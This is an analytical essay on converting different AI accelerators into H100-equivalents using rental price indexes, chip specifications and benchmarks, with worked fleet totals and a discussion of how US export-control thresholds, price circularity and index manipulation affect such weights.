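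Comparing rents would avoid much of this, because a customer who needs an H20 for a month cares little about its warranty or resale value. An H20 should rent for 0.47 times as much as an A100 if rents follow peak speed, and for almost twice as much if they follow bandwidth. These predictions are so far apart that even a rough price index could show which is closer. Customers who train models would choose the A100 and those who generate text would choose the H20, so a high H20 rent would mean that text generation sets the price, even if many customers still train models.

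### The Shanghai Metals Market index

A Chinese index that might eventually supply such rents started on July 3, 2026. The Shanghai Metals Market publishes two series every business day. The first, an index, combines transactions with typical public listings after adjusting for differences in configuration. The second gives individual platforms' prices and the range from the lowest listing to the highest. Both cover the public cloud market and exclude military customers, specialized supercomputing and computing that companies build for their own use.

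The company's series have detailed names, so readers can compare chips on the same terms, in the same region and with known memory. The company recommends its summary figures as the main reference because the detailed ones have more gaps. But the summary figures combine versions of a chip with different amounts of memory, so they can mislead readers who are comparing chips.

Suppose a 24 GB card rents for 2 yuan an hour and a version with more memory rents for 3 yuan. If the larger version's share of the data grows from 20% to 50%, the average price rises 14%, from 2.20 to 2.50 yuan, even though neither rent has changed. A separate price series for each version is therefore better than a combined average, even if it is missing a few days.

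The announcement is also unclear about what the index measures. It first describes the index as based on actual transactions and listings, but according to its notes, the data represents public listing prices, and real transactions may fall outside the published range. Until the company explains how much weight transactions get, it is safest to treat the index as a set of asking prices. The ratio of two asking prices is still useful if providers discount both chips by about the same percentage.

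A public index will probably be least informative about the B300, because providers have good reasons not to advertise a chip that the United States bans from China, and contracts like Moonshot's are private. The index is more likely to be reliable for hardware that providers can list openly, such as the 24 GB RTX 4090, the gaming card that the company uses as its example. The index began more than four months before the remote-access rule, so for any chip it covers, anyone can check whether Chinese rents changed direction in mid-November or were already rising.

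## Turning prices into a weight for counting compute

In September 2026, the Shanghai Metals Market launched another index, which gives a single price for several chips. According to its *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026), the company converts the H100, A100, H20, RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B into a "Standard Computing Unit" equal to one H100. The price is based on renting a whole server with eight H100s in China for at least a month, with the server available within two weeks and tax included. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the company's chief computing analyst wants to end the confusion caused by mixed pricing bases.

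But the announcement does not give the conversion factors, which could matter more than all of these terms. Suppose an H100 counts as one unit and an H20 rents for half as much. If the H20 is weighted by its relative peak speed, it counts as 0.15 units, and a unit of computing costs 3.3 times as much on an H20 as on an H100. If it is weighted by its relative memory bandwidth, it counts as 1.19 units, and a unit costs 0.42 times as much.

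Price ratios can supply such factors, and other people can check the result if the prices are public.

### From price ratios to a weight

Nearly all the error in a price-based weight comes from the choice of prices, so it helps to make those choices in a fixed order.

The calculation starts with a reference chip, which should be common, easy to rent and present in every index used. The H100 meets these conditions in 2026. The choice of reference doesn't affect how two fleets compare on any one date, because a different reference divides every weight by the same number. But it does affect comparisons over time, since a rise in the H100's rent lowers the weight of every other chip.

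The next step is to choose one market and one rental term. One-year contracts are the best choice if a single survey covers all the chips. SemiAnalysis has surveyed rental prices since 2023 for nine chip models, from the H100 to AMD's MI355, and for every term from on demand to five years, but most of this data is available only to clients. The price for a longer term may be closer to what owners of big training fleets would pay. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked cloud providers for quotes and found that these could be far below list prices. They concluded that the posted three-year rate came closest to what AI developers would pay, even for shorter commitments. That conclusion rests on a few quotes from before the 2026 shortage, which gave providers less reason to bargain.

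On-demand rates are often the only ones available in public data. They are usable if the series have detailed names, as in *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026), which covers Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

The next step is to calculate the ratio within each index and average it over a window, such as three months, because a single day's ratio can be very misleading. In the lowest of CCIR's three provider tiers, a B200 cost 1.40 times as much as an H100 on April 26, 2026. Nine days later, the ratio was 2.33. A fleet of 20,000 B200s would have counted as 28,000 H100-equivalents on the first date and 46,500 on the second. Each tier has so few operators that a price change at one or two of them could have caused most of the jump.

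Missing data can also bias the average. Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, took asking prices for five GPU models on the marketplace Vast.ai, deleted some of them and recalculated the daily median over 190 days. Deleting whole days did not change the medians for the remaining days. Deleting mainly the cheaper groups of listings (such as machines of a certain size outside data centers) moved the median by about 8% on average. A price ratio would be wrong by that much if one chip lost its cheap listings and the other did not.

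Filling each group's gap with that group's most recent quote, up to seven days old, reduced the error to less than 1%. Repeating the last overall median did not help. The window can therefore omit a missing day, but a missing group of listings needs a substitute.

The next step is to average the ratios from different indexes. The geometric mean is better than the ordinary average because it gives the same answer whichever chip is the reference. If two indexes put a B200 at 1.5 and 3 H100s, the ordinary average is 2.25. With the B200 as the reference, an H100 is worth 0.67 and 0.33 B200s, which average 0.5 and imply that a B200 is worth 2 H100s. The geometric mean, √(1.5 × 3), puts a B200 at 2.12 H100s with either reference.

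In November 2026, the B200's price was 2.04 times the H100's in Sarı's on-demand medians, 2.24 times in Silicon Data's indexes and 3.23 times in the index that EconoTimes quotes. The geometric mean of the three ratios is 2.45. The sources cover somewhat different providers, so the spread between them is more than random noise. Someone who needs a strictly uniform market would have to use only one source, with no other to check it against.

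A published weight should come with its range, market, term and dates. "A B200 counts as 2.45 H100s (2.0 to 3.2), from on-demand rents in three indexes, November 2026" is much more useful than 2.45 alone, because a reader who thinks one of the indexes is unreliable can see roughly how much the weight depends on it.

### A fleet counted three ways

The prices below are in dollars per GPU-hour, as published by Silicon Data for November 21, 2026. The other columns use dense 16-bit speeds and bandwidths from the makers' specifications. The A100 figures assume the 80 GB version.

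| Accelerator | Price | Price weight | Peak-speed weight | Bandwidth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.64 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| H100 | $3.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MI300X | $2.78 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| B200 | $6.94 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.39 |
| B300 | $7.59 | 2.45 | 2.28 | 2.39 |

Now take a company with 100,000 A100s, 50,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s. The next table gives its total in H100-equivalents.

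| Chips | By price | By peak speed | By bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 A100s | 52,900 | 31,500 | 60,900 |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 20,000 B200s | 44,800 | 45,500 | 47,800 |
| Total | 147,700 | 127,000 | 158,700 |

The total is 25% higher by bandwidth than by peak speed, and the A100s account for 93% of the difference. One reason is that the company has five times as many A100s as B200s. The other is that peak speed rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100 while bandwidth rose only 1.6-fold, so an A100's weight relative to an H100 is about twice as high by bandwidth. From the H100 to the B200, the two rose by almost the same factor, so the choice between them hardly affects the B200's weight relative to an H100.

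If the company had 20,000 A100s and 100,000 B200s instead, the three totals would be within 6% of one another. The choice of weight therefore matters most for fleets with many old chips, or with chips that have an unusual balance of speed and memory, such as the H20. (Memory capacity is a more extreme measure than any in the table. The A100 and H100 both have 80 GB, so each A100 would count as a full H100 and the total would be 195,000.)

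The price-based total also depends on the index. Sarı's medians give weights of 0.49 for the A100 and 2.04 for the B200, for a total of 140,300. Keeping Silicon Data's weight for the A100 but using the ratio of 3.23 for the B200 gives 167,400. The gap between these totals is almost as wide as the range across the three kinds of weight, though here the B200 causes most of it. The weight of AMD's MI300X also differs between the indexes, at 0.90 in Silicon Data's prices and 0.74 in Sarı's.

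### How much the ratios move

Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes both rose 57% in the year to November 2026, so a B200 was worth as many H100s at the end of that year as at the start. Readings reported for October 23 ($1.56 for the A100, $2.88 for the H100 and $6.45 for the B200) give weights of 0.54, 1 and 2.24, almost the same as on November 21.

The ratio moved between those dates, though. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the indexes, describes a 10% rise in the H100's price between December 2025 and January 2026, while the B200's stayed flat. The B200's price then rose 24% in March while the H100's barely moved. If the ratio was 2.00 in December and neither price changed in February, it was 1.82 in January and February and 2.25 in March. A three-month window gives 1.95. For the ratio to end the year unchanged, the H100's price must have caught up later.

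Other indexes show less stability. The table gives the B200's price divided by the H100's.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CCIR, tier 1 | April 26 | 1.32 |
| CCIR, tier 1 | May 5 | 1.64 |
| CCIR, tier 2 | April 26 | 1.84 |
| CCIR, tier 2 | May 5 | 1.84 |
| CCIR, tier 3 | April 26 | 1.40 |
| CCIR, tier 3 | May 5 | 2.33 |
| SemiAnalysis composite | April | 1.30 |
| Ornn | Early September | 1.95 |
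| Sarı | November 5 | 2.04 |
| Silicon Data | November 21 | 2.24 |
| EconoTimes | November 28 | 3.23 |

At the lowest of these ratios, 20,000 B200s count as 26,000 H100-equivalents, and at the highest, as 64,500. Both extremes have weaknesses. The lowest comes from SemiAnalysis, which blends contract surveys into its H100 composite but not its B200 one. The highest, from late November, comes from an index in which an H200 cost more than two H100s, which suggests that its H100 price was unusually low. The other ratios still range from 1.3 to 2.3.

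The B200 seems to have gained on the H100 between spring and autumn, since all the autumn ratios are higher than most of the spring ones. But the spring and autumn ratios come from different sources, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The B200's ratio to the H200 has not followed a steady trend either. Tunguz's figures show it rising in the spring, while a16z's imply that it fell 13% from January to October.

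A longer window smooths out such swings but responds later when the value buyers place on a chip really changes. A three-month window would have smoothed out most of the movement in early 2026. It would still have shown the difference between spring and autumn, as it should, because customers may well have found more uses for the B200 as its software improved.

### Fixed weights and updated weights

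Changing price ratios create a problem for anyone who tracks a fleet over several years. Suppose a company has 100 H100s and 100 B200s. A B200 is worth 1.5 H100s in the first year and 2.25 in the second. Even if the company buys nothing, its total rises from 250 to 325 H100-equivalents.

Now suppose it buys another 100 B200s in the second year. Its growth depends on which weights one uses.

| Weights | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Growth |
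|---|---|---|---|
| First year's for both totals | 250 | 400 | 60% |
| Second year's for both totals | 325 | 550 | 69% |
| Each year's own | 250 | 550 | 120% |

The 120% overstates the expansion, because 75 of the 300 added units come from a higher valuation of B200s the company already owned. The other two figures are both legitimate. Economists often take their geometric mean, known as a Fisher index, which here gives growth of about 65%. For a longer period, one can calculate this growth for each pair of neighboring years and multiply the results. The product is a good measure of growth, but it no longer gives the fleet's worth in H100s at any particular date's prices.

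A fixed base date is simpler, and it ensures that the total changes only when the fleet does. However, any oddity in the base prices stays in the series permanently. Someone who took weights from CCIR's lowest tier would count every B200 as 1.40 H100s with a base date of April 26, but as 2.33 with a base date of May 5. This is another reason to use a window.

A change in the rent of the reference chip, here the H100, also changes every other chip's weight, even if the other rents stay the same. Between early September and late November 2026, the B200's rent rose 42% while the H100's fell 10%, though the two H100 prices come from different indexes. The B200's weight would have risen from 1.95 to 3.07, adding 22,600 H100-equivalents to the measured compute of a fleet of 20,000 B200s. The fall in the H100's rent alone would have raised every other chip's weight by 11%.

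A chip released after the base date has no base-date price, so its weight has to be linked to that of an older chip. If Rubin rents for 1.6 times as much as the B200 once both are widely available, and the B200's base weight is 2.24, then Rubin's weight is 1.6 × 2.24, or about 3.6. The timing of the link matters a lot because later totals carry forward any distortion in the prices used. In November 2025, during a glut of B200s, the B200 cost only 10% to 20% more than the H200, so a link made then would have undervalued the B200 in every later total.

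Zhu found a similar problem in prices for AI models, where new models tend to launch at about the same price as the older ones they outperform. An index that followed each model's own price fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with about 40% for one that adjusted for capability. Half of the adjusted fall came in two months when important new models arrived. If chip makers also launch better products at prices that are low for their performance, a link based on launch prices will miss much of the improvement. It is safer to wait until the new chip has been on the market for several months.

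Current weights are best for a one-off comparison of two fleets. If the weights are updated each year to measure growth over time, the old totals need to be recalculated with the new weights.

### Chips that have no market price

Some of the largest fleets contain chips that their designers keep rather than sell. Google's TPUs are the main example. When Cottier and colleagues wrote in 2024, Google rented out some TPUs but had never sold any, so there were no purchase prices. They used two methods to estimate what each TPU cost Google.

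Their low estimate starts from the cost of manufacturing an H100 cluster, which they put at $8,665 per GPU. They multiply this by the TPU's speed relative to the H100 and by an adjustment for its age, because the same speed cost more to build in earlier years. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, the relative speed is 0.28 and the age adjustment is 1.48, which gives about $3,600. Subtracting the cost of the rest of the server leaves $2,203 for the chip.

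The high estimate for the TPU v4 is what a GPU of equal speed would have sold for. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, so it cost about $13,750 in between. The TPU v4 is 88% as fast as an A100, so its high estimate is $12,119.

| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Price of equivalent GPU | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | $2,650 | $11,263 | $5,463 |
| TPU v2 | $2,619 | $9,752 | $5,054 |
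| TPU v3 | $2,591 | $10,742 | $5,276 |
| TPU v4 | $2,203 | $12,119 | $5,176 |

The manufacturing cost is too low because it leaves out research and development, the higher unit cost of smaller production runs and the cost of designing the chip with Broadcom, while the GPU price is too high because it includes NVIDIA's profit. Cottier and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the two, about $5,000 for every TPU version. They consider their hardware costs accurate to within a factor of about four for models trained on TPUs and two for those trained on GPUs.

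The two estimates for the TPU v4 differ by a factor of 5.5, but most of that difference disappears when each is divided by the H100's value on the same basis. By manufacturing cost, the TPU v4 is worth $2,203 ÷ $5,346 = 0.41 H100s. By price, with a new H100 at about $32,000, it is worth 0.38. The error becomes large only if the two chips are valued on different bases. Dividing the TPU's manufacturing cost by the H100's price gives 0.07, and dividing the TPU's equivalent price by the H100's manufacturing cost gives 2.3. The geometric mean of the two TPU estimates, $5,176, also gives a misleading weight of 0.16 when divided by the H100's market price.

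The agreement between 0.41 and 0.38 is not strong evidence, though, because both methods scale the price by peak speed. Neither accounts for whether customers would pay more for a TPU because of its memory or less because of its software. The age adjustment is also wrong for this purpose. It helps to estimate what Google paid in 2021, but a buyer today would not pay more for a chip because it was expensive to make then. Without the adjustment, the weight based on manufacturing cost is 0.28, the ratio of peak speeds.

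The adjustment itself looks reasonable for estimating costs. It assumes that the price of a given speed falls by about 28% a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which compares the costs of storing and regenerating AI content, finds a 30% annual fall for 16-bit arithmetic, although it also relies on Epoch AI's hardware data. Using 30% would raise the estimated cost of the TPU v4 by about 4% and that of the much older TPU v1 by almost 30%.

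Where a rental price exists, it is better than either estimate. Google rents out its TPUs through its cloud, and Amazon does the same with its Trainium chips. A TPU's hourly rate should be divided by Google's rate for an H100 on the same terms and in the same region, so that any general markup cancels. The result would still be less reliable than the ratio between two NVIDIA chips, because Google is in effect the only seller of TPUs and may set a low rate to attract customers or a high one to keep the chips for itself. Customers also have to adapt their software to TPUs, which lowers what they will pay but is no obstacle for Google's own engineers.

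For a TPU version that Google uses only internally, the nearest rented TPU is a better starting point than a GPU because the two TPUs run similar software. If the rented version has a price weight of 0.8 and the internal one is 1.5 times as fast, the internal one gets a weight of 1.2. This still assumes that value rises in proportion to speed.

### Errors that show up in practice

Mixing rental terms is probably the easiest mistake to make, and it gives a ratio that doesn't describe a choice any customer faces. In Sarı's November medians, dividing the B300's committed price by the H100's on-demand price gives 1.3, and dividing the B300's on-demand price by the H100's committed price gives 2.9. Both are outside the range of 1.5 to 2.4 from consistent terms.

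Mixing prices from different regions causes even larger errors. In late November 2026, sellers in China were asking at least $3 million for a B300 server, while a new H100 server in the United States cost about $285,000. The ratio of those prices is 10.5, compared with 1.9 when both prices are American. A comparison of Chinese and American computing power should also use one set of weights for both countries. If each fleet is weighted by prices in its own market, an "H100-equivalent" means something different in each total.

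Server and network costs can enter the calculation twice, or for only one of the chips. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao et al., 2026), a study of used V100s, prices a B200 at one eighth of a $600,000 server, including its networking, but takes the H100's price from the used market. The paper explains this openly, and the method is fine for estimating what a particular machine would cost. Used as a weight, however, these prices make a B200 worth 4.1 H100s ($75,000 ÷ $18,500). Comparing the prices of new servers gives 2.1 ($600,000 ÷ $285,000), which is close to the ratio of rents.

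Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. When they have the price of a whole server, they divide it by the number of chips and apply only the 1.23. The $75,000 price for the B200 already includes the server and network, so applying both factors would count them twice and give $151,000. The 1.64 comes from three older generations and may be too high for newer chips, since a breakdown of an H100 server that they cite implies about 1.4.

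A rent needs neither factor. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on billing for AI reasoning, estimates that a GPU costs $2.40 per hour of customer use, excluding electricity and assuming that customers use it 70% of the time. On the paper's assumptions, this includes about $1.50 for the server, 27 cents for networking and storage, 24 cents for operations and 41 cents for hosting.

The decision to subtract the 92 cents that does not pay for the server depends on what the total is for. If the total should reflect the work that a running fleet can do, the full rents are right, because customers compare everything they pay with what they get. Measuring the hardware alone requires subtracting the other costs. Subtracting 92 cents from each of Silicon Data's prices lowers the A100's weight from 0.53 to 0.33 and raises the B200's from 2.24 to 2.76. The example fleet shrinks by 6%, to about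 138,000 H100-equivalents. Using the same deduction for every chip is crude, since a B200 server needs far more power and cooling than an A100 server, but it shows how sensitive an old chip's weight is to costs that have little to do with the chip.

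## Choosing between price, specification and benchmark weights

Chips can be weighted by price, by specifications or by benchmarks, which time them on actual work. Governments and most researchers use specifications, and engineers use benchmarks. The choice hardly matters for a B200, which counts as 2.24 H100s by Silicon Data's November prices and 2.28 by peak speed, but it matters a lot for an H20, a B300 or an MI300X.

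### The measures in US export rules

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and multiplying by 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheet speeds already include both, so TPP is peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The rules use dense speeds and take the highest result if formats differ.

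On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so multiplying bits by speed gives the same result in every format. The B300 is an exception. Its 16-bit speed gives 16 × 2,250 = 36,000, the same as a B200's, but its FP4 speed gives 4 × 14,000 = 56,000.

Performance density divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Without it, a maker could stay under a TPP limit by selling smaller chips of the same quality, which the buyer could connect in larger numbers. The thresholds date from October 2023. The stricter category covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

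The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of about 814 square millimeters, for a density of 2.9. It is below all of these limits, although its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth became an explicit limit on chip exports to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials review these exports case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, the type of memory attached to accelerators. The table applies both limits to the makers'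 figures.

| Accelerator | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| A100 80GB | 4,992 | 2,040 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example along with the H200. In this case the government evidently chose the chips first and then set the limits.

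A new 25% US tariff on some chips also uses both TPP and memory bandwidth. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one of the tariff's ranges covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth within set limits. The bandwidth condition separates the H200 from the H100, which TPP alone could not do.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on whether a data center supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Limiting the total compute of a data center with several kinds of chips requires a way to add up the compute of different chips.

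### How researchers count H100-equivalents

Epoch AI publishes the best-known counts of H100-equivalents. It estimates how many chips of each model a company has bought or installed and multiplies each estimate by the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by the H100's. The weight depends only on this specification, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100 despite its larger memory.

The choice of number format can still change the result. Google's TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion operations per second with both 16-bit and eight-bit numbers, while the H100 is twice as fast with eight-bit numbers. The TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.28 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.14 in eight-bit, so a fleet of 100,000 would count as 28,000 or 14,000 H100-equivalents. The B300's weight is 2.3 in either format but 3.5 by TPP. Published totals may not be comparable if they use different formats.

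### Benchmarks and prices per token

A benchmark weight is the ratio of measured outputs:

benchmark weight = (tokens per second per chip) ÷ (tokens per second per H100)

SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark of this kind, InferenceX. It repeatedly tests open models on chips from several makers with up-to-date software, so the results improve as the software does. It records each chip's output at different speeds per user, because a provider that promises each user fast text has to use smaller batches and gets less output from each chip. Each chip therefore has a curve instead of a single number, and the ratio between two chips' outputs depends on the speed per user.

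Someone who turns a benchmark into a weight must therefore choose a model, a text length, a speed per user and a number of chips sharing the work. These choices can change the weight a lot. In the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, an H200 was worth seven H100s when each chip worked alone and 1.5 when eight worked together.

Platts quotes its chip rents per million output tokens as well as per GPU-hour, as 吳 reports. Converting one unit into the other requires an assumption about how many tokens each chip generates:

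price per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour)

Dividing a chip's hourly price by its price per million tokens gives the throughput assumed in the token price. If an H100 costs $3.00 an hour and 25 cents per million tokens, it generates 12 million tokens an hour. If a B200 costs $7.00 an hour and 20 cents per million tokens, it generates 35 million, which gives a benchmark weight of 2.9. The price weight, the ratio of the hourly prices, is only 2.3. The two weights would be equal if the price per token were the same on both chips. Otherwise they differ by the ratio of the prices per token, which is 1.25 here.

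These prices describe the chip's cost per token. Silicon Data's token index instead blends what model providers charge their customers. Those charges can't be used to weight chips, because the customer pays the same whichever chip generated the text.

### The arguments for prices and specifications

Prices count everything that customers care about, including features that no formula covers. The GB300, for example, uses the same accelerator as the B300, but a full rack links 72 of them closely enough to run one large model. A weight based on the speed of each chip gives no credit for the links. Prices do, and SemiAnalysis surveys contract rates for the B300 and GB300 separately, so its clients can see roughly what customers pay for the larger system. (The difference also covers the GB300's extra processors.)

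Customers also have a good reason to get the comparison right. Renting 1,000 B200s for a year at $6.94 an hour costs about $61 million. A customer who overestimates the chips' output by 10% wastes about $6 million, far more than a week of tests would cost. People who write datasheets or export rules don't lose money in this way when a chip performs worse than expected.

But many customers can be wrong at once, or unable to use what they are renting. The B200's low price in November 2025 reflected a temporary glut rather than the chip's worth. Averaging prices over several months smooths out a short glut, but not a shortage that lasts a year.

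Specifications are public, the maker fixes them when it designs the chip, and they are the same in Shenzhen and California. A regulator can calculate a chip's TPP before deciding whether to allow the first sale, when the chip has no market price yet.

The usual objection to specifications is that makers can exaggerate them or design around a limit. Exaggeration is fairly easy to handle. The January rule requires a US laboratory with no ties to the exporter to test samples of the chips, and the exporter has to explain any change in specifications since launch. Designing around a limit is harder to prevent, as the H20 showed, but NVIDIA had to give up 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed to get under the 2023 thresholds. If a legal limit depended on price instead, a maker might get under it by discounting the chip.

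A more serious objection to using specifications is that two chips with the same specifications can do very different amounts of work. The standard example is AMD, because of its software. Weak software lowers a chip's price today, but a large lab can write its own and use the speed the hardware already has. That is a reason to prefer specifications when estimating what a determined buyer could eventually do with a chip.

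### Testing the weights on real work

Ornn's cost calculations for September 2026 provide a test for three chips. Dividing a chip's rent by its cost per token gives its output, which depends only on the benchmark result because the rent cancels out. With Llama 2 70B and short texts, an H200 generated about 1.13 times as much text as an H100, and a B200 about 3.2 times as much.

The training comparison uses MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit timed runs of a fixed task. In NVIDIA's 2024 submissions, an H200 fine-tuned (further trained) the same model about 1.1 times as fast as an H100, and a B200 about 2.2 times as fast. The B200 was 2.0 times as fast as the H100 at training a much larger model from scratch. The table compares these results with Ornn's early-September prices and the specifications.

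| Measure, with the H100 as 1 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured training speed | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Measured text generation | 1.13 | 3.2 |
| Rental price | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 2.39 |

Peak speed is the best guide to training performance. It understates the H200's performance by about 10% and overstates the B200's by 4%, while prices overstate the H200's by 26% and understate the B200's by 11%. The price index could be slightly off, but not by enough to change this ranking.

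None of the simple measures predicts the text-generation results well. In those results a B200 is worth 3.2 H100s, which prices understate by 39%, peak speed by 29% and bandwidth by 25%. A likely reason is that NVIDIA runs such benchmarks in FP4, a four-bit format, on Blackwell chips like the B200, and in FP8 on Hopper chips like the H100, which have no FP4 circuits. In the fastest format each chip supports, the B200 has 4.5 times the H100's peak speed. A customer who doesn't trust four-bit numbers gets much less than 3.2 H100s' worth of output from a B200, and that customer may well be the marginal renter.

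If renters did only these two kinds of work, the B200's price should have been between 2.2 and 3.2 times the H100's, depending on the mix, but it was only 1.95 times. The H200's price ratio, 1.39, was above both of its benchmark results. September prices therefore reflected something that this benchmark does not measure. For the H200, that may well be performance in long conversations, where its calculated advantage is about 1.5 when eight chips share a model, much closer to its price ratio.

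Prices are a better guide to the worth of AMD's accelerators. In its first MLPerf submission with Llama 2 70B, in August 2024, the MI300X generated text about as fast as an H100. Weighting by peak speed would count it as 1.32 H100s, and weighting by bandwidth as 1.58. Its price in November 2026 was 0.74 to 0.90 times the H100's, which is too low for that benchmark but closer than the bandwidth figure.

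So peak speed is a suitable weight for training on NVIDIA's chips, and bandwidth is suitable for long conversations on large, well-run clusters. For generating short texts, only a benchmark is suitable. Prices are most useful for comparing different makers' chips, or when nobody knows what the chips are used for. The evidence is thin, as it covers one language model and two NVIDIA comparisons, and the training results are two years older than the prices. Repeating the test with InferenceX results and same-day prices would show whether the B200's low price in September was typical.

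### When a control moves the price

Using prices to set export controls is circular, because the controls change the prices. Suppose a rule bans exports of any chip that rents for more than twice as much as an H100. A new chip rents for $6.30 and the H100 for $3.00, so the ratio is 2.1 and the ban applies. Chips meant for foreign customers now stay in the United States, where the extra supply lowers the new chip's rent by 10%, to $5.67. The ratio falls to 1.89 and exports become legal again. Foreign demand then pushes the rent back up to $6.30.

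Ordinary price noise would cause a similar problem. If this hypothetical rule used the B200's price ratios from CCIR's lowest provider tier, a shipment would have been legal at the end of April 2026 and illegal nine days later.

The November rule shows how the circle could mislead an official. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments, but the rule also freed up chips outside China. An official who looked up the B300's American rent in December to judge the chip's value would get a lower figure partly because of the rule, while the Chinese rent would be higher partly for the same reason.

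A general shortage distorts price weights less than a shortage of one chip. If B300s are scarce and their price ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.0, the measured computing power of a company's B300s rises by a quarter. An official could take this as a reason for stricter controls, which could make the chip even scarcer where they apply.

Using prices from before an export control became public removes most of the circularity. It also helps to compare chips with the same legal status, average prices over at least three months and then keep the weights fixed. But the method fails for a chip like the H20, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the export rules, because it never had a price in a market without them.

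### A large seller in a thin index

A seller can change a chip's weight without intending any harm. Suppose one company has a quarter of the weight in a B200 index and the other providers charge $9.00. If that company were SpaceX, the rent cut that Parekh describes, from $15.50 to about $11, would alone lower the index from $10.63 to $9.50, or by 11%. If SpaceX rented out no H100s, the H100 index wouldn't change, so the B200's weight would also fall by 11%. The measured size of a fleet of 100,000 B200s would then fall by about 24,000 H100-equivalents, even though the number of chips was the same.

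Some companies could also have a motive to manipulate the index. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, presents planned futures on H100 and B200 rents as giving AI compute its first public reference price. These futures would let traders profit from a change in an index, and using the same index in law would increase the potential gains from manipulating it. For example, if a chip maker may export 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and a B200 counts as 2.24, it can sell about 44,600 B200s. If the weight drops by 10%, it can sell about 5,000 more, worth about $200 million at $40,000 each. Paying a few providers to lower their posted rates for a quarter could cost far less than that.

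The median provider's price is harder to move than the average, because a single company can shift it only as far as the next price in the ranking. A longer averaging window also helps, since a 30% error that lasts one week changes a three-month average by only 2.3%. Comparing several indexes makes a sudden move in one of them easy to spot. None of these precautions works well when only three or four companies rent out a chip, as is usually the case just after a launch.

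By comparison, a specification is very hard to manipulate in secret. The maker can lower it by selling a slower chip, but that also lowers the performance the buyer gets.

### A specification formula fitted to prices

One way to combine the approaches is to let prices decide how much each specification counts, and then fix the formula:

weight = (peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)^*f* × (bandwidth ÷ H100's bandwidth)^*b*

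At Silicon Data's prices for November 21, 2026, an A100 counts as 0.53 H100s and a B200 as 2.24. The formula reproduces both weights exactly if *f* is 0.26 and *b* is 0.68. With those values, doubling a chip's peak speed raises its weight by 20%, while doubling its bandwidth raises it by 60%.

The fitted formula gives sensible weights for some chips it was not fitted to. It puts the H200 at 1.28, close to most of the observed prices, and the B300 at 2.24, a little below its price weight of 2.45. But it puts the MI300X at 1.47, far above its price weight of 0.90, because neither specification includes software.

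Its weight for the H20 is 0.69, which is a reasonable compromise between 0.15 by peak speed and 1.19 by bandwidth, but this number is sensitive to the prices used. With Sarı's prices, which put the A100 at 0.49 and the B200 at 2.04, *f* becomes 0.45 and *b* becomes 0.40, and the H20's weight drops to 0.46. The change would make little difference for fleets of ordinary chips, because their speed and bandwidth have risen together. The formula is weakest for chips designed to get around export rules, because they never follow that pattern.

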